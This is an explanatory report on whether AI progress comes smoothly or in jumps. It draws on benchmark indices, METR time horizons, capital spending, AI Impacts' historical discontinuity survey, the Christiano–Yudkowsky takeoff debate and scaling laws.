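# Will AI Progress Be Smooth or Jerky? Capability Jumps, Uneven Adoption and Investment Cycles

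## What would it mean for AI progress to be smooth or jerky?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is smooth if it follows a steady curve that people can extend and plan around, and jerky if it comes in irregular bursts, stalls or reversals. Whether it is smooth or jerky depends first on the kind of progress: what AI models can do, how much people use them, or how much money goes into them.

The three can look very different over the same period. Epoch AI, a research group, combines leading models' test results into one score, and it found that the best score rose roughly linearly after April 2024, by about 15 points a year. Spending has been jerkier. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta put more than $210 billion into data centres, chips and other long-lived assets in the third quarter of 2026. By the count in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), that was 22% more than in the previous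 quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. Then on 29 October, although Google's models had not become any less capable, shares of its parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 13%, cutting its market value by about $500 billion. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that cloud revenue had more than doubled but total revenue and earnings had missed forecasts.

### Capability, adoption and investment

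Capability means what a model can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. The basic tool for measuring it is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a score, usually the percentage that the model gets right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right and the test can no longer distinguish between them.

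The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined score mentioned above, is based on the method in that paper. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, and estimates how hard each one is using models that were tested on several of them. This allows comparisons between two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Scores are meaningful only relative to one another, on a scale that Epoch AI set by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

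A more tangible measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays skilled professionals to do most of its hundred-odd software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has even odds on tasks that take a human expert two hours, though the model itself usually works much faster.

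Adoption is actual use by people and firms. It can be measured by the number of users, how intensively they use a product, or how much they pay. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available, whether or not anyone adopts it. Investment is the money put into AI. Much of it is capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, and most of that buys compute, the computing power developers use to train and run their models. These sums can grow very quickly. The AI developer Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

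One of these curves might be smooth while another is not. Ho and colleagues found that capability, on their scale, rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute, so multiplying compute by ten adds about the same increment whatever the starting point. If methods stay the same, a steady rise in test scores therefore requires spending that multiplies at every step, and somebody has to decide each time whether to fund it.

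Adoption depends on a different kind of decision. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he sees one fast exponential in what models can do and another, downstream of it, in their spread through the economy. A start-up can adopt a coding tool months before a large food company, which has to get it approved by its lawyers and security staff, justify the expense, and then plan a rollout to, say, 3,000 developers. Adoption within that company happens in a jump, but total adoption across thousands of companies may rise smoothly unless many of them decide at about the same time.

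Investment can also be irregular, sometimes for mundane reasons. In October 2026 Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, even though its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

Patel doubted that adoption is separate from capability. He pointed out that companies hire people all the time, which is slow and risky, whereas an AI model can read a firm's files and messages in minutes. If firms still don't hand over the work, perhaps the models can't do it. This objection has some merit, since METR concedes that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work and that models do worse on messier ones. Part of any gap between test scores and use may therefore come from the tests. But capability can't explain all of the gap, because a developer at a bank gets the same model later than one at a start-up.

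### Jumps, changes of slope, stalls and reversals

A discontinuity is a sudden jump above the earlier trend. The usual way of sizing one comes from AI Impacts, a research project that studied how often technologies have leapt ahead (its survey is the subject of the next section). It measures the jump in years of progress at the old rate:

size in years = jump above trend ÷ previous yearly rate

If a metric has been rising by 2 points a year and suddenly gains 30, it has made 15 years of progress at once. When time has passed since the last data point, the calculation first subtracts the progress expected over that time. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by 2 units a year, and now reaches 800. The trend would have brought it to 610, so the excess is 190 units, or 95 years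 of progress at the earlier rate.

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), AI Impacts calls a jump "moderate" if it equals 10 to 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it equals more. It reserves "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend, because a departure from a trend based on sparse or noisy data isn't very surprising.

What happens after a jump matters at least as much as its size. If the invented metric gains its 30 points and then goes back to gaining 2 a year, that is a level jump, and the metric stays permanently 15 years ahead of its old schedule. If the yearly gain rises from 2 points to 6, that is a slope change. A slope change doesn't require a jump and may be invisible on the day it happens. But the metric then pulls ahead of its old trend by 4 points a year, and after seven and a half years it has the same 30-point lead.

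A jump and a faster trend can also occur together. In 1956 the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, put the airspeed record about 19 years ahead of trend, and the record's average growth rose from 16 miles per hour a year to 129. Something similar seems to have happened with reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found both a one-off rise and a trend two to three times as fast on three of the four measures it checked.

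A stall is a period of little or no progress, and a reversal is a fall. The formula handles neither well. AI Impacts does not count catching up, so if nothing happens for a hundred years and then a hundred years' worth of progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero. This rule makes sense for testing whether a technology has got ahead of its trend, but it means that an extremely jerky history can contain no discontinuities.

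The common measures of capability cannot show reversals. Epoch AI's default method plots only models that beat every earlier one, so the line can flatten but never fall. Use and spending can fall, however. An "AI winter" is a period in which funding and interest drop sharply, which does not require any loss of capability.

Two further cases look like discontinuities but don't count as them. The first is a metric that starts from zero. AI Impacts excludes these in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), because the first unit of any new product represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of such products. The same caution applies to user growth reported for a newly launched app. The second case is a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Each step would be only a little faster than the one before, so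 progress would not strictly be discontinuous, though AI Impacts grants that a fast enough loop would feel much like a discontinuity to the people living through it.

### Smooth does not mean slow

Steady exponential growth is smooth, and it can be extremely fast. On the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, which is roughly a sevenfold increase each year. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to about 330 hours, or two months of full-time work, in three years without any jumps. Amodei describes the progress he expects as smooth but steep exponentials.

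The words have the same meaning in the older debate about advanced AI. The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. The essay adds that progress would still count as continuous even if the gap were short.

Growth this fast also makes years a poor unit for measuring discontinuities. On METR's trend, a ten-year discontinuity would take 28 doublings at once, an increase of about 250 million times. Thresholds that suit ships and cathedrals will hardly ever be met in AI, so months are more useful. A model with four times the previous record horizon, released a month after the record holder, would be about seven and a half months ahead of the trend. That would be a big event in the industry, but it would fall far short of AI Impacts' lowest category.

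The choice of axis also affects how smooth progress looks. On an ordinary axis, a quantity that keeps doubling seems to have just taken off whenever the graph is drawn, because each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth put together. On a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same height, the same numbers form a straight line. Epoch AI noted when it launched the ECI that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. The steady 15 points a year in the opening example therefore corresponds to a roughly eightfold yearly increase in the length of task that a model can manage.

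It isn't obvious that either picture is the right one. The spacing of the ECI depends on an assumption about how capability turns into test scores, which Ho and colleagues write as

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A different curve would stretch some gaps between models and shrink others, so the order of the models is more reliable than the distances between them.

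The same formula shows how a single benchmark can be misleading. If α is 1 and capability rises in steps of 2 units, from 5 units below the benchmark's difficulty to 5 units above it, the scores are about 1%, 5%, 27%, 73%, 95% and 99%. Someone who watched only this test would report a slow start, a breakthrough and then a plateau because of how the test converts capability into scores, even though capability rose steadily.

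The same problem arises with older technologies. When the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889, it was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structures ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for structures still standing at the time. The assumed shape of the trend can matter just as much. The steamship *Great Eastern* was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself rises. So a claim that AI has jumped means little unless one knows which metric, trend and scale it uses.

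### Commitments made years ahead

Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, and investors must pay for them whatever happens to demand. In remarks reported by Fortune (2026), Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year. If he bought compute on the assumption that this would continue, he said, the company would go bankrupt if growth was only fivefold or if the tenfold growth arrived a year late. Fivefold growth could be perfectly smooth, but smoothness helps a planner only if the planner also knows the growth rate. Larger firms face a similar risk. At the end of September 2026, Google had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, on top of servers it expects to last six years and buildings it expects to last seven to forty.

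Researchers who test models have to build their tests before the models arrive. METR already treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, because its current suite has too few tasks that long. At one doubling every 131 days, a new suite with room for three doublings would last about thirteen months, and a single level jump could put a model beyond its range on the day of release. Waiting to see whether the trend has changed works poorly, because changes are slow to detect and false alarms are common. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling in the pace of progress took two to three months to show up in the data, and their method raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

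Governments are slower still, and a stall may be as hard for them to handle as a jump. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, argued that a plateau would make legislators complacent and discredit those who had warned them. Meanwhile, computing power would keep getting cheaper and more firms would build AI into their operations, so the next advance would spread faster than the last and leave less time to respond. Leicht wrote before the 2026 spending boom, but his argument doesn't depend on the boom's size. He advised giving regulators the staff and access to follow the field themselves, because rules that assume one curve will fit badly if progress follows another.

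## How often have past technologies advanced in sudden jumps?

One argument for expecting smooth progress in AI is that technologies seldom jump ahead of their trends. AI Impacts checked this against the history of ships, bridges, explosives, medicines and other technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five that each brought between ten and a hundred years. This was more than Grace had expected. But the researchers were looking for jumps, so it is hard to say what their count implies for AI.

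### How the researchers looked for jumps

The researchers started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. These came from questions they posted on Facebook and Quora, people hoping to win a bounty, and Google Images searches for abrupt-looking graphs. For each promising suggestion, they looked for something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day, and for enough old data to show a trend. They skipped metrics that nobody cares about. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished, and the rest yielded 37 or 38 trends (Grace gives both figures, and the statistics use 38).

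The size of a jump is measured against the earlier rate of progress. For each data point, AI Impacts calculated the average rate between the previous record and an earlier one, using judgment to choose a period that looked like a single trend. It treated growth as linear or exponential unless the data very clearly had another shape. When progress sped up, the researchers waited for two surprising points in a row before switching to a new, faster trend. A point with fewer than two predecessors could not count as a jump because there was no earlier trend to compare it with.

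This procedure found 88 jumps of at least ten years, but only 20 were judged robust, and Gutenberg's printing press was not among them. The figures for European book production have one point every fifty or hundred years, and the point after the press stands out no more than other points from nearby centuries.

The 20 robust jumps came from 15 events, because one event can affect several metrics. These are the ten large ones:

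| Event | Year | Metric | Years of progress at once | Multiple of previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of structures | about 8,500 | 4.8 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | 5 to 6 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 | 32 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Same | 1,335 | 78 |
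| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | 2.5 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | 4 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 | 1.9 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 | 2,400 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 | 35 |
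| YBCO, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 | 2.7 |

The five smaller events were the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2, some pellets that reached space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa. The Eiffel Tower's 10,000-year lead over the all-time height record failed the robustness test because that record had barely changed for centuries. Grace expects more checking to change many details, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three events.

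### Two large jumps in detail

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that "Fat Man", the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki, represented about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Explosives are usually scored by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same job as one kilogram of the explosive. Early gunpowder, which the paper dates to about the year 800, scored 0.5, and the best explosive of 1942 scored 1.85, so explosive power doubled roughly every 600 years. Fat Man scored about 4,500, a little over eleven more doublings, or about 6,800 years of progress. Other ways of drawing the earlier trend still gave more than three thousand years.

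Atomic bombs brought a leap in explosive power per kilogram, but the cost of explosive power didn't obviously change. In 2014 dollars, an early atomic bomb cost around $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 once the average includes the cost of the Manhattan Project. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough, partly because the TNT price covers only the raw explosive, not the rest of a conventional bomb.

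The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how a jump can come out of gradual progress. The record speed for ships had risen from about 11 knots in 1841 to 26 knots in 1909, or 0.22 knots a year. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across at an average of 106 knots. The extra 80 knots represent 361 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the ten years that had passed since the last record leaves 351. (An exponential trend through the same points would make it only about 100.)

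The transatlantic speed record jumped in one day in 1919, although planes had been getting faster for sixteen years. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the best ocean liners averaged in 1909, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Improvements in planes' speed did not affect the record until a plane could fly the roughly 1,600 miles between landfalls.

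Missiles also brought a sudden jump in speed. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any plane in 1957. Grace points out that someone following progress in rockets could have predicted this jump.

### Penicillin and other breakthroughs that were not jumps

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* found no sudden drop in American syphilis deaths equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, although syphilis was one of penicillin's main uses. The largest departure from the trend was worth five years, and it came around 1940, two years before the United States had produced enough penicillin to treat ten people. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, also without a jump, but those figures start only in 1941 and reveal little about the earlier trend.

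Part of the explanation is that the older treatment worked. Arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of the patients who completed the course, and early penicillin doesn't seem to have done better. But the course took about a year and had serious toxic effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received a full dose. Penicillin took about eight days, so nearly everyone could finish. That was a huge improvement, though another had come only around 1910, when the arsenic drug Salvarsan replaced mercury, which had poisoned many of the people who took it.

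Other famous inventions look less abrupt than their reputations suggest. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 put cotton cleaning perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the data are too noisy for this finding to be robust. Two obscure earlier gins may have brought much bigger gains. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped to set off the current era of AI, was only a few years ahead of its trend. Chess programs improved so steadily that a 2008 data point four years ahead of trend stands out.

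### What the large jumps had in common

Four of the ten large jumps were in the speed of getting something across the Atlantic, where a new technology counts only once it can cover the whole distance. More generally, jumps clustered in product features, meaning qualities such as a ship's size that are useful but not the main point of the product. The 16 trends in such features averaged 4.6 jumps each, including non-robust ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Only three trends came close to measuring overall value after costs. They had no jumps, but they were also the hardest to measure, so the researchers may have missed some.

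A feature can leap ahead because somebody decides to pay for it. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought an enormous ship was a good idea. It apparently never filled its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Armies may have been able to build such a gun for some time before then but not thought it worthwhile.

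New physics contributed to the jumps in nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. It probably isn't enough to cause a jump on its own, since the eight trends in basic physics were not especially jumpy. The bomb also involved a sudden burst of spending, about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

Jumps often came with a change in the rate of progress, which is perhaps the most useful pattern for a forecaster. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Record superconducting temperatures, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBCO and 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress. Epoch AI also found fast progress after reasoning models arrived.

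The practical benefits often came later as well. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) suggests that the first version of a technology almost always has little practical value, and that improvement then comes very quickly. The first transatlantic telegraph, for example, worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words.

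### From the count to a base rate

Thirty-two percent of the trends had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts describes its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies because the researchers chose trends in which they suspected jumps. The 32% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of such a jump in AI.

Sempere, in *A prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. Sempere judged that 12 of them had seen a big jump, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8%. Although this sample is fairer, the judgments are looser because they rest mostly on one person's reading of encyclopedia articles. For example, Sempere counted the transistor as a big jump because of the MOSFET, the type that made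 integrated circuits practical, but the cost of computation kept falling at almost the same rate when the MOSFET appeared in 1959.

The estimated chance of a jump in AI also depends on whether one counts jumps per year or per advance. In the AI Impacts data, large robust jumps occurred about once in a thousand years of a trend, which would give AI a 1% chance per decade. But they made up 1.4% of new data points and accounted for 14% of all progress. AI models set new records many times a year, so if jumps depend more on the number of advances than on the passage of time, the yearly rate is much too low for AI.

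Measuring jumps in years of progress creates the opposite problem, because it makes jumps look larger in slow fields than in fast ones like AI. Explosives improved so slowly before 1945 that a sudden 12% gain would have equalled a century of progress. Six of the ten large jumps multiplied the previous record by six or less, which is less than METR's time horizon grows in a year.

A participant in the discussion of Sempere's essay considered an extreme case in which the United States had secretly spent $1 trillion on an AI project when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. At the rate AI computing was then growing, this ten-thousandfold leap would have equaled slightly under four years of progress. AI Impacts would not have counted it as even a moderate discontinuity. The rarity of jumps equal to a century of progress is therefore weak evidence that AI won't surprise people,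 because a much smaller jump could still upset their plans.

Another participant objected to the exercise because almost anything looks continuous if a researcher finds enough precursors afterwards. It might be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for people outside the field. European ships grew over centuries, for example, but their effects on the Aztecs were sudden.

### Whether human-level AI would be an exception

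AI Impacts drew its conclusion before it finished the count, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. It took the base rate to be extremely low and considered eleven reasons why AI might jump on the way to human-level ability. It was not persuaded that any of them justified an estimate far above the base rate, although it called the question open.

It often replies that the supposedly special property of AI is common among technologies that did not jump. For example, a developer with one human-level system could quickly run a huge number of copies, which might look like a sudden increase in the world's supply of intelligence. But people can copy any software. A new audio player can spread to millions of machines without causing a jump, because it replaces players that were only slightly worse. Copying would amplify a jump in capability that had already happened,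 but it's hard to see how it could cause one.

The survey is harder to apply to products with no predecessor, because it left out metrics that start from zero. Human-level AI might do something that no earlier system could. AI Impacts answers that any important new ability should also affect some broader metric with a history, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. The telegraph cable, for example, was the first of its kind but still competed with ships at carrying messages. This approach works only if somebody has chosen the right broader metric and kept records of it.

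The later count weakens the premise somewhat. More than half of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, robust or not, so "extremely low" now seems too strong, even allowing for how the researchers chose the trends. But the replies to the eleven arguments don't depend on the exact rate. Someone who expects a large jump still has to explain why AI is more likely to have one than other technologies.

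### Is AI in the same reference class?

AI may not be comparable to ships and bridges. Suppose someone in 1800 had learned that a future bomb would run on physics that nobody yet understood. They could have learned little about its power from the history of gunpowder, and nothing from the history of bridges. If general intelligence is as different from today's AI as nuclear fission is from gunpowder, the base rate of sudden jumps in past technologies is nearly irrelevant. Sceptics reply that nobody has identified anything in AI that corresponds to the new physics. They would start from the base rate and adjust it as evidence about AI came in.

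Nuclear weapons are a confusing analogy for AI because two different things about them were sudden. Grace (2015) explains in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that people who make the comparison usually mean the chain reaction, in which a pile of fissile material goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive. The 7,000-year jump in explosive power seems to have come instead from the huge gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in atomic nuclei, so the jump is poor evidence that AI would take off through a feedback loop of its own.

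AI also doesn't have to fit into a single class. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares it with nuclear technology for its risks, the Industrial Revolution for its effect on the economy, and fifty years of computing for its continuity with earlier technology. The most natural comparison for capability is probably earlier AI, but the survey included only two such trends, chess and image recognition. Neither had a substantial jump, and the image-recognition trend covered just two years before AlexNet. Sempere's own estimate of the chance of a large, robust jump in AI at some point was 30%, well above the 8% for technologies in general, but it was based on intuition.

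The record of big objects suggests that AI need not progress smoothly, even if developers are mostly making existing systems bigger. Trends in the size of things had more than five jumps each, over twice the average. In a LessWrong discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one reader doubted that AI would resemble big ships and buildings, whose size followed the underlying technology very loosely. The reader argued that the AI capabilities people worry about are worth far more than a tall building, which presumably gives developers a reason to pursue them as soon as they can.

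Growth in AI spending has also left less room for a jump like the *Great Eastern*. When the largest projects cost $100 million, a government or a rich company could in principle have outspent them a thousandfold. Four companies together now invest more than $210 billion a quarter, so even a tenfold increase would cost over $8 trillion a year. A developer could still surprise its rivals by devoting far more of its existing chips to a single model.

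## Why might AI capability improve smoothly?

The best-known argument for smooth AI progress relies on heavy spending by many competitors. Paul Christiano made it in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* and defended it in 2021 against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to arrive suddenly and disastrously. (A takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it.) Other arguments rely on the many separate improvements that go into AI, or on the predictable gains from extra computing power.

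### Worse versions come first

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build. If many groups are trying, and the worse version is nearly as useful, somebody will build it first. He therefore expects very powerful AI before incredibly powerful AI, and he thinks the earlier systems will already have changed the world a great deal by the time the more powerful ones arrive.

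Profit gives developers a reason to build less capable AI systems before more capable ones. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. In a passage discussed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Christiano argues that raising half as much six months earlier would almost certainly have been worthwhile. That money would have paid for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and its owner would have had six months of "absurd profits".

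Christiano predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by about 3% a year and takes more than two decades to double. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" takeoff would be very fast by today's standards. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

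The main counterexample to smooth progress is that humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability. Traits under selection change gradually, he argues, while others can change very quickly as a side effect. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more steadily. This fits the AI Impacts survey, in which jumps clustered in product features and the few measures of overall value had none. Yudkowsky thinks the human case still proves that a small change in design can greatly increase ability.

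### Crowded fields and easy gains

Christiano summarized his position in two general claims in Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021). He argued that giant jumps are rare when many people are making slow, steady progress on a problem, and that many people usually work on a problem when it is worth a lot of money. He offers both as descriptions of what typically happens rather than as laws, so applying them to AI is a guess.

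The first claim depends on easy gains running out. A single AI project can go from useless to working when someone adds a missing technique, and Christiano expects this to happen all the time. But the leading projects have usually found that technique already, so the best performance in the field hardly improves. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was a larger jump. Christiano attributes it to a large laboratory entering a contest in which individual programmers had been setting the records, and he estimates that it equaled only a few years of progress.

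Christiano thinks nobody should be able to repeat this in an industry that has invested trillions of dollars. In 2021 he estimated annual research and development spending at roughly $10 billion for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and he expected it to rise far higher before AI became transformative. He conceded that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year. Spending has risen quickly since then, but not that abruptly. For example, capital expenditure at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta less than doubled in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

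A new method could still overtake the old one. Christiano expects the new method to start out worse and improve faster, as cars did when they competed with horses. In a small field, people may not notice the new method until it wins, but in a large one, investors pay attention well before that, and an observer can plot the progress of both methods and estimate when the new one will pull ahead. An observer who tracked only the old method would miss the change, just as someone who forecast transport by extrapolating improvements in horse breeding would have missed the rise of cars.

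Rob Bensinger raised a different objection in a discussion with Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Suppose there is an algorithm, unlike anything in use today, that can reason about science as well as a human without needing much compute. Investment can't change whether such an algorithm exists. Christiano's argument can still hold, because crowding affects how people find the algorithm. With thousands of researchers looking, someone is more likely to find a clumsy version early, though this helps his argument only if a clumsy version works at all.

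### Many parts and many small discoveries

Progress in many of the busiest areas of machine learning has been fairly consistent from year to year. This is puzzling because the field has had relatively few important ideas, and one might expect each to have produced a spike in performance.

One possible reason is that AI systems have many parts, so slow progress on one may be offset by faster progress on another. Aircraft engineers, for example, work on engines, wings and software at the same time. An AI model is simpler than an aircraft, since it mostly repeats the same few components, but training one also depends on chips, the code that runs on them, ways of splitting the work among thousands of machines, and many adjustable settings. Improvements in any of these let a developer do more with the same budget. Chips in particular seem likely to improve steadily.

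Progress could also be smooth if nearly all discoveries are small. They could even all concern the same component, as long as there were enough of them each year. Large discoveries probably tend to come early in a field's history, because people are looking for them and there are more ways to stumble on one. Progress in a field should therefore become smoother as the field ages.

Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, likewise hold that most scientific progress is incremental. They gave groups of AI agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to make useful progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimization theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. If AI research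 goes the same way, there will be many more small contributions to average over, which should make progress smoother. The results might still reach the public in batches if people can't check them as fast as agents produce them.

Progress may also be smooth because it depends on how much researchers know. People learn at a fairly steady rate, so a field's knowledge may grow steadily even when one hard problem is holding everyone up. Mathematics may have worked this way to some extent, but the idea is very hard to test. Some unidentified factor may also make progress steady in many fields, or people may be wrong to expect so much irregularity. Neither explanation would give forecasters much reason to be confident that the pattern will last.

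Of these explanations, many small discoveries seems the most convincing one to compare AI against, because it gives a specific prediction of how much progress should vary.

### Scaling laws

Compute is the most predictable contributor to AI progress. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to models of different sizes, that relates a model's error to the resources that went into training it. For compute it usually has this form:

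error = E + A ÷ C^α

C is the amount of compute, E is the error that would remain however much compute a developer used, and A and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. Error depends on the amount of training data in a similar way. The exponent α is usually small, so returns diminish sharply. If α were 0.05, ten times as much compute would remove about 11% of the error above E, and halving the error above E would take about a million times as much compute.

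CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an older example from programming. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million increased the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to about 75%. The projected share was about 80% for $1 billion and 90% for $1 trillion. These figures imply that each tenfold increase in spending from $100 million upwards removes about a fifth of the remaining failures.

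Diminishing returns make capability growth expensive but also smoother. On these figures, a developer that secretly spent ten times as much as its rivals would raise its pass rate from 75% to 80%, and doubling the budget would add less than two percentage points. Developers can also buy compute in almost any quantity, so there should be models of intermediate strength between a weak one and a strong one.

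Scaling laws leave two large gaps in the case for smoothness. They describe average error, but a particular useful ability may still appear suddenly as that average falls. They also hold only while methods stay roughly the same. CSET notes that the record pass rates had already exceeded its figures because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models. These new methods had therefore done more than a huge increase in spending, and a scaling law can't predict whether people will find such methods at a steady rate.

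### How much averaging helps

The case for steady ingenuity rests on averaging. Suppose that improvements of equal size arrive independently, at an average rate of n a year. The number in any particular year then has a standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) of √n. As a share of a normal year's progress, that is

√n ÷ n = 1 ÷ √n

If a field makes 100 improvements a year, its yearly progress varies by about 10%, and roughly two years in three bring between 90 and 110 improvements. If it makes four a year, its yearly progress varies by about 50%, and about one year in eleven brings one improvement or none. Progress also varies more over shorter periods. A field with 100 improvements a year makes only about eight a month, so its monthly progress varies by about 35%.

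Real improvements differ in size, and a few large ones can undo most of the smoothing that comes from having many small ones. Suppose a field has 99 small improvements a year and, on average, one large discovery worth as much as the other 99 combined. Yearly variation is then about 50%, the same as in a field that averages four equal improvements a year. Counting papers or new techniques is therefore a poor way to judge smoothness unless one also knows how much the largest ones contribute.

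Improvements may not be independent either. Suppose 100 equally important research projects each make a yearly contribution whose standard deviation equals its average. If the contributions are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of total progress is 10% of its average, as before. If each pair has a correlation of just 0.1, the figure is about 33%, and adding more projects can't bring it below about 32%. Some correlation seems unavoidable because AI developers buy similar chips, borrow one another's methods and often depend on the same investors. A chip shortage, for example, would slow many projects at once.

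Smooth progress may also be part of the reason a field becomes crowded. A field that offers many small improvements attracts people because ordinary researchers can contribute and get paid for it. Crowding is therefore good evidence that small gains are available today, but weaker evidence that no large one remains to be found.

In the comments on the 2021 debate, Christiano guessed that big jumps account for about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale, and relatively smooth improvements for the other 90%. He was thinking of algorithms for problems such as scheduling and finding routes through networks, and said he didn't know them deeply. His guess is close to the 14% that AI Impacts found for large, robust jumps in its hand-picked trends.

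If jumps account for 10% of progress, how much progress varies from year to year still depends on their size. Suppose progress averages 100 units a year, 90 of them from small improvements of one unit each. If the other ten come from an average of one ten-unit jump a year, yearly progress varies by about 14%. If they come from an average of one 100-unit jump a decade, it varies by about 33%, and a year with a jump brings about twice the usual progress. Most progress would be smooth in both cases, but the second would be much harder to plan around.

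### What would count as evidence against smooth progress?

In November 2021, Yudkowsky proposed EfficientZero as a test case. The program had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. By one estimate, the most efficient version of MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, would have needed about four times as many. Christiano suspected that the true gain was larger, but he didn't think it refuted the case for smooth progress. He roughly estimated that the two previous years had brought about fourfold and twofold gains. Few people were working on the problem, and it had little economic value.

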